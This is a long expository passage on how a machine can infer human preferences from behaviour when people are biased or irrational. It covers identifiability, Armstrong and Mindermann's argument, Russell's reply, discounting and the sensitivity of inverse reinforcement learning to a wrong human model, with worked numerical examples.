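*Deriving meaning from others' emotions* points out that studies of what people infer from emotions mostly give observers an obvious cause for the expression, such as a test result or an offer in a negotiation. Faces are harder to read when the cause isn't given. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that intense joy and intense distress can look alike, and that people from different cultures see different emotions in the same face.

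One way to allow for this is to combine the face with the situation. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* gives the standard formula:

P(emotion | situation, face) ∝ P(emotion | situation) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)

Suppose someone smiles after losing their wallet. If people are happy half the time in general, 80 per cent of the time when they smile, and 10 per cent of the time after losing a wallet, the formula gives a 31 per cent probability that this person is happy. As the title of that study indicates, people combine the two sources only to a limited extent, and some do so more than others. A machine that learns from people's labels may therefore copy their mistakes.

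People also control which emotions they show. Suppose Priya hides her disappointment half the time, out of politeness to the waiter. If she does look disappointed, the probability that she wanted B is still 0.72, because politeness halves both of the probabilities in the table. But a neutral face is now weaker evidence, and raises the probability that she wanted A only to 0.76 instead of 0.84. Faking disappointment weakens the evidence more, and someone who knows that a machine is learning from their face has a reason to fake. If people who aren't disappointed pretend to be one time in five, perhaps hoping for a refund, a disappointed face leaves the probability that she wanted B at only 0.51.

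### Regret as evidence

Regret involves comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently, so it seems directly relevant to identifying mistakes. If Omar regrets his email the next morning, that is a reason for the machine to treat the email as a product of anger rather than a sign that he doesn't value the relationship.

But regret is also a judgement, and it can be wrong. Someone who turns down overpriced flood insurance may regret it after a flood. Their regret confirms that they didn't want to lose their furniture, but it doesn't show that they chose badly given what they knew. Someone may also apologise more because they want to keep their job than because they regret what they did.

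Regret also depends on the person's state when they look back. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that people who were tired or in another hot state attributed past behaviour mainly to such states, while people in a cold state underestimated the influence of those states. This was true whether they were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. Once Omar is calm again, he may conclude that he sent the email because he dislikes his colleague, when he was mostly angry. His explanation would then mislead a machine that treated it as accurate.

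Precautions can be better evidence of preference than apologies because people have to give something up to take them. If Omar sets his email program to hold every message for ten minutes, he accepts a delay to all his messages so that he can stop a few, much as Beth took a longer route to avoid the donuts. But this shows only what he wants when he is calm, as the women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia were when they made their plans.

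## Checking whether the data can separate preferences from biases

Omar's ten-minute delay on his emails doesn't show whether the calm Omar or the angry one is making the mistake. The same difficulty came up with temptation, planning depth, attention and commitment, because several combinations of a hidden influence and a preference can fit the same behaviour. More observations distinguish these combinations in some cases but not in others.

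A reward function is identifiable under a given human model if unlimited data would single it out. Rawat and Rust call the lack of identifiability a basic problem for economics and machine learning. It matters most when a machine has to learn what a person wants, because that requires the correct reward function. It matters less when the machine only has to imitate the person. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function that produces the right behaviour is then enough.

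Some ambiguity is harmless even then. If we add 5 to the reward of every action in a task of fixed length, the person's ranking of plans stays the same. Other ambiguity disappears when the machine watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Ambiguity is hardest to resolve when we don't know how the person plans.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could infer about an irrational person's preferences. They assume the machine already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and how the world responds to each action. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the machine can already predict everything the person does.

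They then split the person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including every bias and limitation, so it plays the role of the human model. A pair fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

A person's behaviour depends on both their reward function, which represents their preferences, and their planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

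In an example of Russell's, someone chooses between a lump of coal and $1,000. Suppose they always take the money. Every row of this table predicts that choice.

| How the person plans | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the option they value more | Money more than coal |
| Picks the option they value less | Coal more than money |
| Takes the money regardless of what they value | Nothing in particular |
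| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | To do whatever they in fact do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing whatever they in fact do |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In each, either the planner or the reward function just encodes the person's behaviour.

A cautious machine might look for a plan that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits this strategy. For any plan the machine adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. In the example of the coal and the money, suppose the most anyone could have at stake is 10. Fetching the money loses nothing if the person values money at 10 more than coal, but loses 10 if they value coal at 10 more than money. Tossing a coin loses 5 on average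 either way. Whatever the plan, the two losses add up to 10, so at least one must be 5 or more.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A formal version compares theories by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs each one. A machine could give simpler planner-reward pairs a higher prior probability, which might favour the reasonable pair.

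A program's length depends on the language, and someone could design a language that expresses the reasonable pair in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. These include applying a planner to a reward function, reversing the sign of both, and building a planner that always returns a given policy. Using these operations to turn any fitting pair into a degenerate or reversed one must add at most a small constant c to the program's length. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

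Under that condition, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c of the shortest pair that fits. The proof works by construction:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a fitting pair, and call its length L.
2. Add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs the policy.
3. Add an instruction that builds a planner which always returns this policy, and attach a reward function of zero everywhere.

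This gives a degenerate pair whose program is at most L + c bits long. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs. If L is a million bits and c is 100 bits, then no explanation of the person, however sensible, is more than 100 bits shorter than the claim that they want nothing.

The argument about opposite preferences is shorter still. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

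−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, so someone who wants the opposite and plans backwards does exactly the same things. The instruction that reverses a pair also restores it, so neither version can be more than c longer than the other. A small difference in length can still matter, because under the usual prior each extra bit halves the probability, and ten bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But nothing guarantees that the shorter version is right. In most programming languages, finding the smallest number in a list takes as many instructions as finding the largest.

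Armstrong and Mindermann also believe the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between people. In one study they cite, subjects disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

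This part of the case is weaker. Human behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. If brains work by wanting things and planning imperfectly to get them, the reasonable pair could still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where "the universe begins empty, and then the following events happen" fits every observation. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

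Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. If the measure also counts a program's running time, the explanation that the person wants nothing is still among the simplest, because its planner only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs. But a modeller could evade that rule by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

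Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation isn't enough and that the machine also needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Still, they hope that a few simple assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

### Russell's reply

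Russell responded to this argument in his Future of Life Institute interview, using the example of former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov smiled and shook his fists when he won, and was angry with himself when he lost. It is logically possible that he wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best move he could find, and looked delighted after winning when he was trying to look unhappy. According to Russell, an outsider can reverse every part of an explanation and still account for everything they see, which is an old idea in philosophy that Donald Davidson called radical interpretation.

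Russell objects that the reversal makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a chess player resigns whenever they have an obvious checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say that they want to win. Similarly, it would be "daft" to say that someone who keeps choosing $1,000 over a lump of coal really prefers coal but is too stupid to pick it. He therefore proposes assuming minimal rationality, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine can start with those choices and work back to harder ones.

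The assumption rules out most rows of the table, including the planner that picks the less valued option and the one that would take the money even if the person valued coal. It does not rule out the fourth row, because someone who picks the action with the highest immediate reward chooses correctly whenever the reward is immediate. In that row the person wants to do whatever they do, so Lee Sedol would have wanted to play each of his losing moves. To exclude this, the machine also has to assume that people want the same things in hard positions as in easy ones. Using easy choices to interpret hard ones relies on that second assumption.

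It is also unclear which choices are obvious. Lighting a cigarette takes as little calculation as choosing between coal and money. If "obvious" only means easy to work out, minimal rationality implies that the smoker prefers to smoke. If it also excludes choices made under temptation, someone has to specify which choices those are. Russell's assumption handles limited calculation better than weakness of will.

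Russell grants that "we have to make some assumptions", which is what Armstrong and Mindermann set out to prove formally. He says of Armstrong, "I don't think we radically disagree", and suggests that they differ in emphasis. The ambiguity doesn't worry him, because people regularly infer one another's preferences reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in these judgements, and take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

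According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an observer who sees something as having preferences is taking a stance towards it. This extends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The extended version also covers agents that may pursue their preferences badly. If people take this stance by instinct, that would help explain why the assumption seems too obvious to mention. But a machine won't make the assumption unless someone builds it in or trains the machine on human judgements.

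### Knowing the bias exactly

One might expect the problem to go away if psychologists could tell the machine exactly how a person plans. Skalse and Abate's work on non-exponential discounting shows that it doesn't always. Skalse and Abate illustrate how such a person plans with a gym membership. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Joining costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefits, worth 30, arrive a step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth

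−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. A naive planner joins and never exercises. A sophisticated planner foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. If nobody makes random errors, the sophisticated planner behaves just like someone who has no interest in being fit.

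Choices reveal more when the person makes random errors. Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited data from a naive planner who follows the Boltzmann rule determine the differences in value between actions in every state, but nothing else about the reward function. The same is true of a sophisticated planner, whose values take account of what their later self will really do. In both cases, the values are the discounted ones the person sees when choosing.

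A helpful machine needs more than that. Suppose someone chooses every evening between a treat now and a workout that pays off in four days. Again k = 1, so the payoff feels a fifth as large as it is. Two reward functions might explain the choices.

| | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff from the workout | 5 | 0 |
| How large the payoff feels four days ahead | 1 | 0 |
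| Treat's advantage when the person chooses | 1 | 1 |
| Treat's advantage without discounting | −3 | 1 |

With β = 1, A and B both predict that the person takes the treat 73 per cent of the time, however long they are observed. So the machine can't determine which is right, even though it has the exact discount curve and unlimited data. This matters if it is meant to help the person act on their long-run preferences, because it should encourage the workout under A and leave them alone under B.

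Skalse and Abate's proofs use the same trick. They add some amount x to an early reward and a larger amount to a later one, chosen so that the person's discounting shrinks it back to x. The two additions cancel out for the person, but not for a planner who discounts differently. This can change which plan is best under exponential discounting, whether the person plans naively, sophisticatedly or resolutely. The trick works in almost any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the person can influence where they go next. The only condition on discounting is that the person and the new planner discount the first step of delay differently.

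These results concern what a machine can learn in a single environment. Suppose the workout now pays off in nine days instead of four, so the payoff feels a tenth as large as it is. Under A, the treat's advantage rises to 1.5 and the person takes it 82 per cent of the time, while under B nothing changes. Adding the second delay identifies both rewards, provided the person values the payoff equally in both cases and the discount curve is right.

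Varied choices can also narrow an ambiguity without removing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a person who makes the best use of costly attention and whose rewards differ between environments. It gives inequalities that hold if and only if the person's choices fit this description. Solving them produces a range of possible preferences and attention costs.

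### Hidden beliefs and distorted experience

Even if we assume that someone is perfectly competent, their beliefs remain uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has learned exactly how each treatment affects a disease and the patient's blood pressure. An observer can't tell which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, because two internal models of the world fit all the observations but favour different treatments. In other cases, an observer can rule out some decisions, especially when the new situation resembles one that was common in the data.

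A person may also misjudge how their choices turned out. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while the machine observes only the choices. Suppose a diner's favourite restaurant serves a good meal 60 per cent of the time, but the diner remembers half of the bad meals as good. Its meals then seem good to the diner 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the time. If the same distortion applies to every restaurant, the diner will choose exactly as an unbiased diner would in a town with better restaurants. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which of the two diners made them.

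One proof shows that a machine can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more when they already expect good ones. The machine arranges a run of bad results from the option the person favours. An unbiased person learns from these and switches, while a sufficiently confident biased person keeps choosing the same option. The proof assumes that the machine has a model of both types of person and knows how confident the person was beforehand. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the person expects. For example, someone who overlooks some good meals but always notices bad ones would react to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased person would. An assistant would also need a good reason to give someone bad results on purpose. Nobody has yet settled whether a machine could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

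### The smoker's choice for next week

The smoker from the beginning smokes on nine days out of ten. With β = 1, this implies that

preference for smoking + temptation = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

A second kind of choice can replace the assumed temptation of 3 with a measurement. Suppose that the person also decides in advance whether to smoke on particular days next week, that these decisions are binding, and that they pick smoking 31 per cent of the time. If no temptation affects a choice made a week ahead, and β is the same, then

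preference for smoking = ln (0.31/0.69) ≈ −0.8

Subtracting this from 2.2 gives a temptation of 3.

The machine needs a fair amount of data to infer the sign of the preference reliably. If the 31 per cent comes from 100 advance choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to −0.4. If the person chose smoking in three of only ten advance choices, the interval runs from about −2.2 to 0.5, which includes a preference for smoking.

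No amount of data can check the other assumptions, and the answer changes if they are wrong:

| What is true of the advance choices | Preference for smoking | Temptation on the day |
|---|---|---|
| They are free of temptation and β = 1 | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| They are free of temptation but β = 0.5 | −1.6 | 3.8 |
| A craving adds 1 in favour of smoking | −1.8 | 4.0 |
| A wish to impress the doctor adds 1.5 against smoking | 0.7 | 1.5 |

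A craving could well affect the advance choices, since the hungry office workers chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week. The case in the last row is more serious because it reverses the preference.

Alternatively, the daily choices may be the accurate ones. The person would then prefer smoking by 2.2, and something, perhaps an idealised picture of life without cigarettes, would distort their advance choices by 3 in the other direction. This fits both percentages perfectly. We can tell from the data that the two kinds of choice differ by 3, but not which kind contains the mistake. Treating the advance choices as free of temptation is therefore a normative assumption of the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though it is plausible and many smokers would endorse it.

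### Evidence that narrows the ambiguity

Other evidence can support or undermine this reading of the smoker, but each kind needs an assumption of its own.

| Evidence | Example | What the machine has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in varied contexts | They smoke less when the cigarettes are out of sight | The context changes the temptation but not the preference |
| Easy choices | They turn down a free carton that would arrive in a month | People usually choose what they want when the choice is obvious, and want the same thing when it isn't |
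| Statements | They say "I want to quit" | They know what they want and aren't just saying what the listener hopes to hear |
| Reactions | They look disappointed after giving in | The feeling reflects what they wanted, and the face reflects the feeling |

Examining a person's internal decision procedure would also require an assumption about what its parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident play, that his hand is better. Someone who could read her decision procedure might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they already knew which part represented her cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

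Combining evidence helps most when the assumptions behind it are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the smoker's statement and disappointed expression each favour a wish to quit by 3 to 1. If their errors are independent, together they favour it by 9 to 1. But if the smoker is pretending because the doctor is in the room, the expression may add nothing to the statement, and together they still favour it by only 3 to 1. A choice the smoker makes alone would then add more than a second remark to the doctor.

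Even if all four kinds of evidence agree, the smoker's choices, words and facial expressions could all indicate the opposite of what the smoker wants, as they do for Russell's imaginary Kasparov. Ruling this out requires assuming that at least one kind of evidence is right more often than not. Obvious choices are a reasonable candidate, and the machine can then use them to check how far to trust the smoker's words and expressions.

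## Guarding against a wrong human model

Even a machine that relies on obvious choices needs a human model for the rest, and every human model is partly wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use an example to show how assuming a particular bias can backfire. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. They work late into the night and still miss the deadline because they underestimated how long the work would take. Hyperbolic discounting gave a sensible account of Alice and the donuts, but a machine that used it to explain the late nights might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

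### Biases that reveal preferences

To measure how much such mistakes cost, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose rewards they had chosen themselves. With real people, they wouldn't have known the right answer. A perfect planner calculates the value of each situation from the formula

value now = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward + γ × value next)

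where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this formula at a time to produce eight biases: random error, an illusion of control over chance events, optimism or pessimism, a distorted sense of gains and losses, caring about the best moment more than the total, and three kinds of short-sightedness (steep discounting, a fixed horizon and hyperbolic discounting).

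They first gave the machine the exact bias and its strength. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight biases had some strength at which the machine inferred rewards better than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses. Optimism helped most. An optimist replaces the real probability of each outcome with

P′(outcome) ∝ P(outcome) × exp(ω × value of outcome)

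so good outcomes seem likelier than they are when ω is above zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a person on ice can slip into a hole and lose 10. One reward lies above the person and another below, one worth 4 and the other 1. Suppose that walking straight to a reward carries a 10 per cent risk of falling in, and that going round the hole costs 0.5. For a rational person, going straight to the larger reward is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, while going round is worth 3.5. They step away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their first step doesn't show which one they want. An optimist with ω = 3.16, the most informative setting in the random environments, treats the risk as practically zero and heads straight for the larger reward, so their first step shows which one it is.

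Random error can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational person choosing between nothing and a prize worth 1, 2 or 3 will always take the prize. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, so the rate reveals the prize's value.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which made their reward function easier to infer.

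### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the machine treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational. They scored its inferences by log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function. If the machine starts with two equally likely reward functions, its log loss is 0.69. If misleading behaviour lowers the probability of the true one to 2 per cent, the loss rises to 3.9. In the simulations, treating a systematic bias as noise could also raise the loss above its starting value, so that the machine would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

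For example, a short-sighted person on the ice might walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann model would infer that the two rewards are worth nearly the same to them. It made a similar mistake about the chess player who missed wins that were many moves away.

The human model didn't have to be exact to be useful. In many cases, a machine that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noise. Confusing a fixed horizon with steep discounting also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. But Chan and colleagues point out that a machine needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

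### How small errors affect the inferred reward

It would be reassuring if a slightly wrong human model always led to a slightly wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the error in the human model by its divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average of

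ln (real probability of the action / probability under the model)

over the actions the person takes. If someone smokes on 90 per cent of days and the model predicts 80 per cent, the divergence is only 0.04.

Their first theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any data, any assumed human model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit but whose reward function the machine gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

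For example, someone who likes the cold might set a heater that runs from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot) to exactly 1, because they have an extreme fondness for a tiny range of settings around 1. People who like heat don't share this quirk, but the machine doesn't account for it and wrongly infers that the person likes heat. The quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour because the range is so narrow, yet it explains the one choice the machine observed. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because their proof places the quirk exactly where the data fall.

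Their second theorem gives a guarantee under stronger conditions:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here c is a positive number that reflects how sharply the data distinguish between nearby reward values. The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits best and that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, the second assumption means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that violates this assumption, because going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

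The guarantee helps only if the human model is already close to correct. The smoker's choices satisfy its conditions within any limited range of values, but leaving out a temptation of 3 is a large error. Given the smoker's real preference, the plain model predicts smoking on 31 per cent of days instead of 90 per cent.

Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the machine and 0.97 for the person, their formula gives a limit of about 167. A person could stay within that limit and still routinely take actions to which the model assigns almost no probability.

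Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, they simulated people who misjudged the effects of their actions, were short-sighted or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually moved the machine's human model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The machine's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the model changed. This was a fairly easy test, because the machine had to infer only one number and its human model was moving directly towards the correct one.

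### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which mismatches are harmless when the machine assumes one human model and the person follows another. The machine's model is robust to a mismatch if every reward function it could infer from the person's behaviour is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the machine would infer an equivalent reward function if its model were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way the model rules out.

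"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best plans or, more strictly, that they rank all plans in the same order. The results below for two common human models assume unlimited data.

| The machine assumes | It finds the right best plans if | It ranks all plans correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | There is no mismatch | Even a correct model is usually not enough |
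| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes the best action most often in every state, and every other action sometimes | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |

A wrong β is therefore harmless for ranking plans, because it only stretches or shrinks all the inferred rewards together. Someone whose errors cluster in hard positions has no single β, but the machine can still find their best plans if the best move is always their most frequent one. This condition fails for the smoker, who smokes on most days but would rather abstain, and for the chess player who never tries a deep sacrifice, even when it is the best move.

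A slightly wrong discount factor is more dangerous than a wrong β. Suppose someone can lend a friend 900 now and get 1,000 back in a year, and they find lending slightly unpleasant, by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment is worth 900 to them now, so the offer is worth −1. With β = 1, they accept it 27 per cent of the time. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 values the repayment at only 890, which makes the loan a loss of 10. To explain why the person accepts so often, it infers that they enjoy lending, by 9. If the sums were 9 and 10, the same mistake would change the estimate by only 0.1 rather than 10.

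Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that for the standard human models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function more than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true of errors about how the world responds to actions. For example, rewards of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails average zero if a coin is fair, but 20 if heads comes up 51 per cent of the time.

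Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this weakness. They note that their proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which a designer could reasonably exclude. The mistake does no harm if the person really cares so little, but it matters more for someone who prefers tea by 1 and chooses with β = 0.01, who behaves in exactly the same way.

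### Worst cases and typical cases

Hong and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, prove that a tiny error in the human model can ruin an inference, but the two groups appear to disagree about discounting. Hong and colleagues find that a wrong discount factor does less harm as the error gets smaller, while Skalse and Abate find that even a very small error is unsafe.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure harm. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing how the person ranks plans, and that two sets of tiny rewards can be close together but rank plans in opposite orders. They also object to assuming a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and to relying on log-concavity without showing when to expect it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that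 uniqueness is a strong assumption and suggest better distance measures for future work.

The two groups also consider different reward functions. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, and in their experiments only one number is unknown. This leaves little room for large rewards that cancel out, like the loan and its repayment. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, so they can always find large rewards that cancel out. Hong and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring for a designer who has good reason to think that only a few quantities matter to the person. The theorems are a greater concern for someone inferring a whole reward function from scratch.

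### Learning the bias from data

The designer might name the wrong bias, so the machine could instead learn how people plan. Shah and colleagues tried this with a differentiable planner, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action. "Differentiable" means the machine can calculate how a small change to any input or internal setting would change the predicted actions. It can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until the predictions match the person's behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

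Adjusting both at once runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's result that many pairs fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and add one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal. The machine first trains its planner on simulated perfect planners, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.
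- The machine knows what the person wants in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

The researchers simulated perfect planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. They simulated each type with and without random errors. The machine inferred rewards from 8,000 demonstrations in grid worlds, then used those rewards to plan. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward its plans earned, averaged over all 12 kinds of people.

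| Human model | Share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, assuming the person is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, using 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann rationality. But all five methods used the same kind of neural network, which plans only approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed perfect choices, the share for people who were perfect planners rose to 98.1 per cent, from 86.9 per cent with the planner learned from known rewards. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for every biased person who made no random errors, although it ignored the bias. Those people usually ended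 up at the best reward anyway, and the machine only had to identify that reward. With unbiased people who did make random errors, the exact calculation earned only 8.7 per cent.

Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers need a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists know about biases. Better neural planners would reduce the loss from approximation, but designers would still have to assume that people plan the same way across tasks. The researchers call this a strong assumption because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

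### Choosing a human model

A designer can also keep several human models and weight them by how well they predict the person's behaviour.

| Human model | What speaks for it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | It is simple, needs little data, and tolerates a wrong β | The person's most frequent action isn't the one they prefer |
| A named bias | The right bias usually beats noise, even at the wrong strength | A different bias is at work, as with the student's paper |
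| A learned planner | It can capture biases that nobody has named | Data are scarce, or the person plans differently in different tasks |
| A weighted mixture | It shows the designer when plausible models disagree | The right model isn't in the mixture |

In a mixture, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R | actions) = sum over models m of P(m | actions) × P(R | actions, m)

With the same two reward functions, the smoker's first ten days favoured a preference for smoking by about 7,000 to 1 under the plain model, and a preference for abstaining by about 6 to 1 under the temptation model. If an assistant starts by giving both models and both reward functions equal weight, after those ten days it assigns a 54 per cent probability to the person preferring smoking. With more days at the same rate, this settles at 50 per cent, because a preference for smoking under the plain model predicts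 the behaviour as well as a preference for abstaining under the temptation model. An assistant this uncertain can ask the person, or avoid doing anything drastic.

The mixture can settle the question when the models make different predictions. Suppose the person chooses smoking in three of ten binding decisions about next week and, under the temptation model, temptation doesn't affect those decisions. The odds that the person prefers abstaining are then about 8,000 to 1. They are this high partly because the machine considers only two reward functions. If the smoker was trying to impress the doctor and neither model allows for that, the mixture will also give a wrong answer with high confidence.

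As a precaution, a mixture of human models can include a fallback model that gives every action the same probability. If the fallback gains weight, none of the other models fits well. The main drawback of a mixture is the amount of computation it needs, because the machine has to work out how a person would plan under every combination of model and reward function.

### Warning signs

A designer should suspect that the human model is wrong when the machine grows more confident but predicts badly in new situations. With the plain model, for example, the machine grew more and more confident that the smoker prefers smoking. The model predicts the daily smoking rate correctly, so testing it on another day wouldn't expose the mistake. Testing it on choices made a week ahead would, because it predicts that the person will choose smoking about 90 times in 100, and they do so 31 times. The designer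 should therefore hold back whole types of situation for testing, not just a random sample of days.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. For perfect planners, the method with neither extra assumption predicted the most moves correctly, 72.4 per cent, although its inferred rewards were almost useless. The exact calculation predicted only 25.7 per cent, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet its inferred rewards were nearly perfect. A mixture that weights models purely by prediction could favour a bad one, so the designer also has to judge whether each model is a believable account of how people choose.

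Implausible inferred rewards are another sign that the human model may be wrong. If the model ignores routines or inattention, the machine may treat a driver's habitual route past work as evidence that she enjoys that road, or her failure to notice ice as evidence that she likes ice. The designer can check whether the person seeks out the supposed reward when nothing else is at stake, for example whether the driver still goes past work on a day off.

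Another useful check is to change the machine's assumptions slightly and repeat the inference. In the loan example, moving the discount factor from 0.89 to 0.91 changes the person's apparent feeling about lending from 9 to −11. An assistant shouldn't rely on an estimate this unstable, even if it fits the data well.

The estimate may also depend on how the choice is presented. Suppose 90 per cent of employees join a pension scheme when their employer enrols them automatically, but only 40 per cent join when they have to sign up. With β = 1, joining appears to be worth 2.2 more than staying out in the first case and 0.4 less in the second. Pooling equal numbers from each group gives 0.6, which describes neither. Some employees may take automatic enrolment as advice, while others may never get round to filling in a form. Either way, the model omits something that affects the choice, and the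 designer still doesn't know which figure is closer to what the employees want.

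## Deciding which departures from rationality to correct

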